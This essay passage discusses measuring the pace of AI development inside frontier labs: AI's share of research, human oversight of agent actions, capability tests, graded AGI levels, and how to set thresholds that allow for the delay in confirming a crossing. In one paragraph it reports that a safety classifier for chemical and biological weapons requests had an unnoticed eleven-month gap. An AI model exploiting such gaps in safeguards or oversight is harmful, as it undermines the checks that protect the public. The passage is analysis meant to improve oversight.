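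Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three other figures for companies to publish: how much of AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators monitor them. The share of research that AI performs is easy to understand but can mislead as it approaches 100%. By Amdahl's law, a rise from 90% to 99% raises the limit on the speed-up from 10 times to 100 times, but on a chart of the share it would look as though automation were levelling off.

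Tests for dangerous abilities can be run without deciding whether a system is general. A system that can break into a power station's computers is dangerous even if it can't follow the plot of a novel. But a failed attempt shows only that the system didn't succeed under those conditions, and safeguards that depend on such tests can fail without anyone noticing. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that a classifier, a program meant to catch dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap that the company hadn't noticed earlier. The gap concerned chemical and biological weapons, a risk the company had been watching for years.

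Graded levels of AGI replace one disputed boundary with several smaller ones. Meteorologists grade hurricanes in a similar way, and a storm becomes Category 3 when its winds reach 111 miles per hour. A storm with winds of 110 does about as much damage, but nobody is badly misled because forecasters also report the wind speed. AI has no equivalent measure that everyone accepts, so levels such as those of Morris and colleagues are most useful when people publish the underlying scores with them.

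Any of these thresholds works better if it is low enough to allow for the delay in confirming a crossing. Suppose a company has to act by the time progress is four times as fast as it used to be, and confirmation takes four months. If the pace doubles every six months, the company must set its threshold at about 2.5 times the original pace. If the pace doubles every two months, the threshold would have to be 1, the pace before any acceleration. The company would then have to act on a forecast instead of waiting to observe the acceleration, as Anthropic's policy allows. Outsiders can check a forecast only if the company shows them what it is based on, and Anthropic's redactions from METR's report included its forecasts for its future models.
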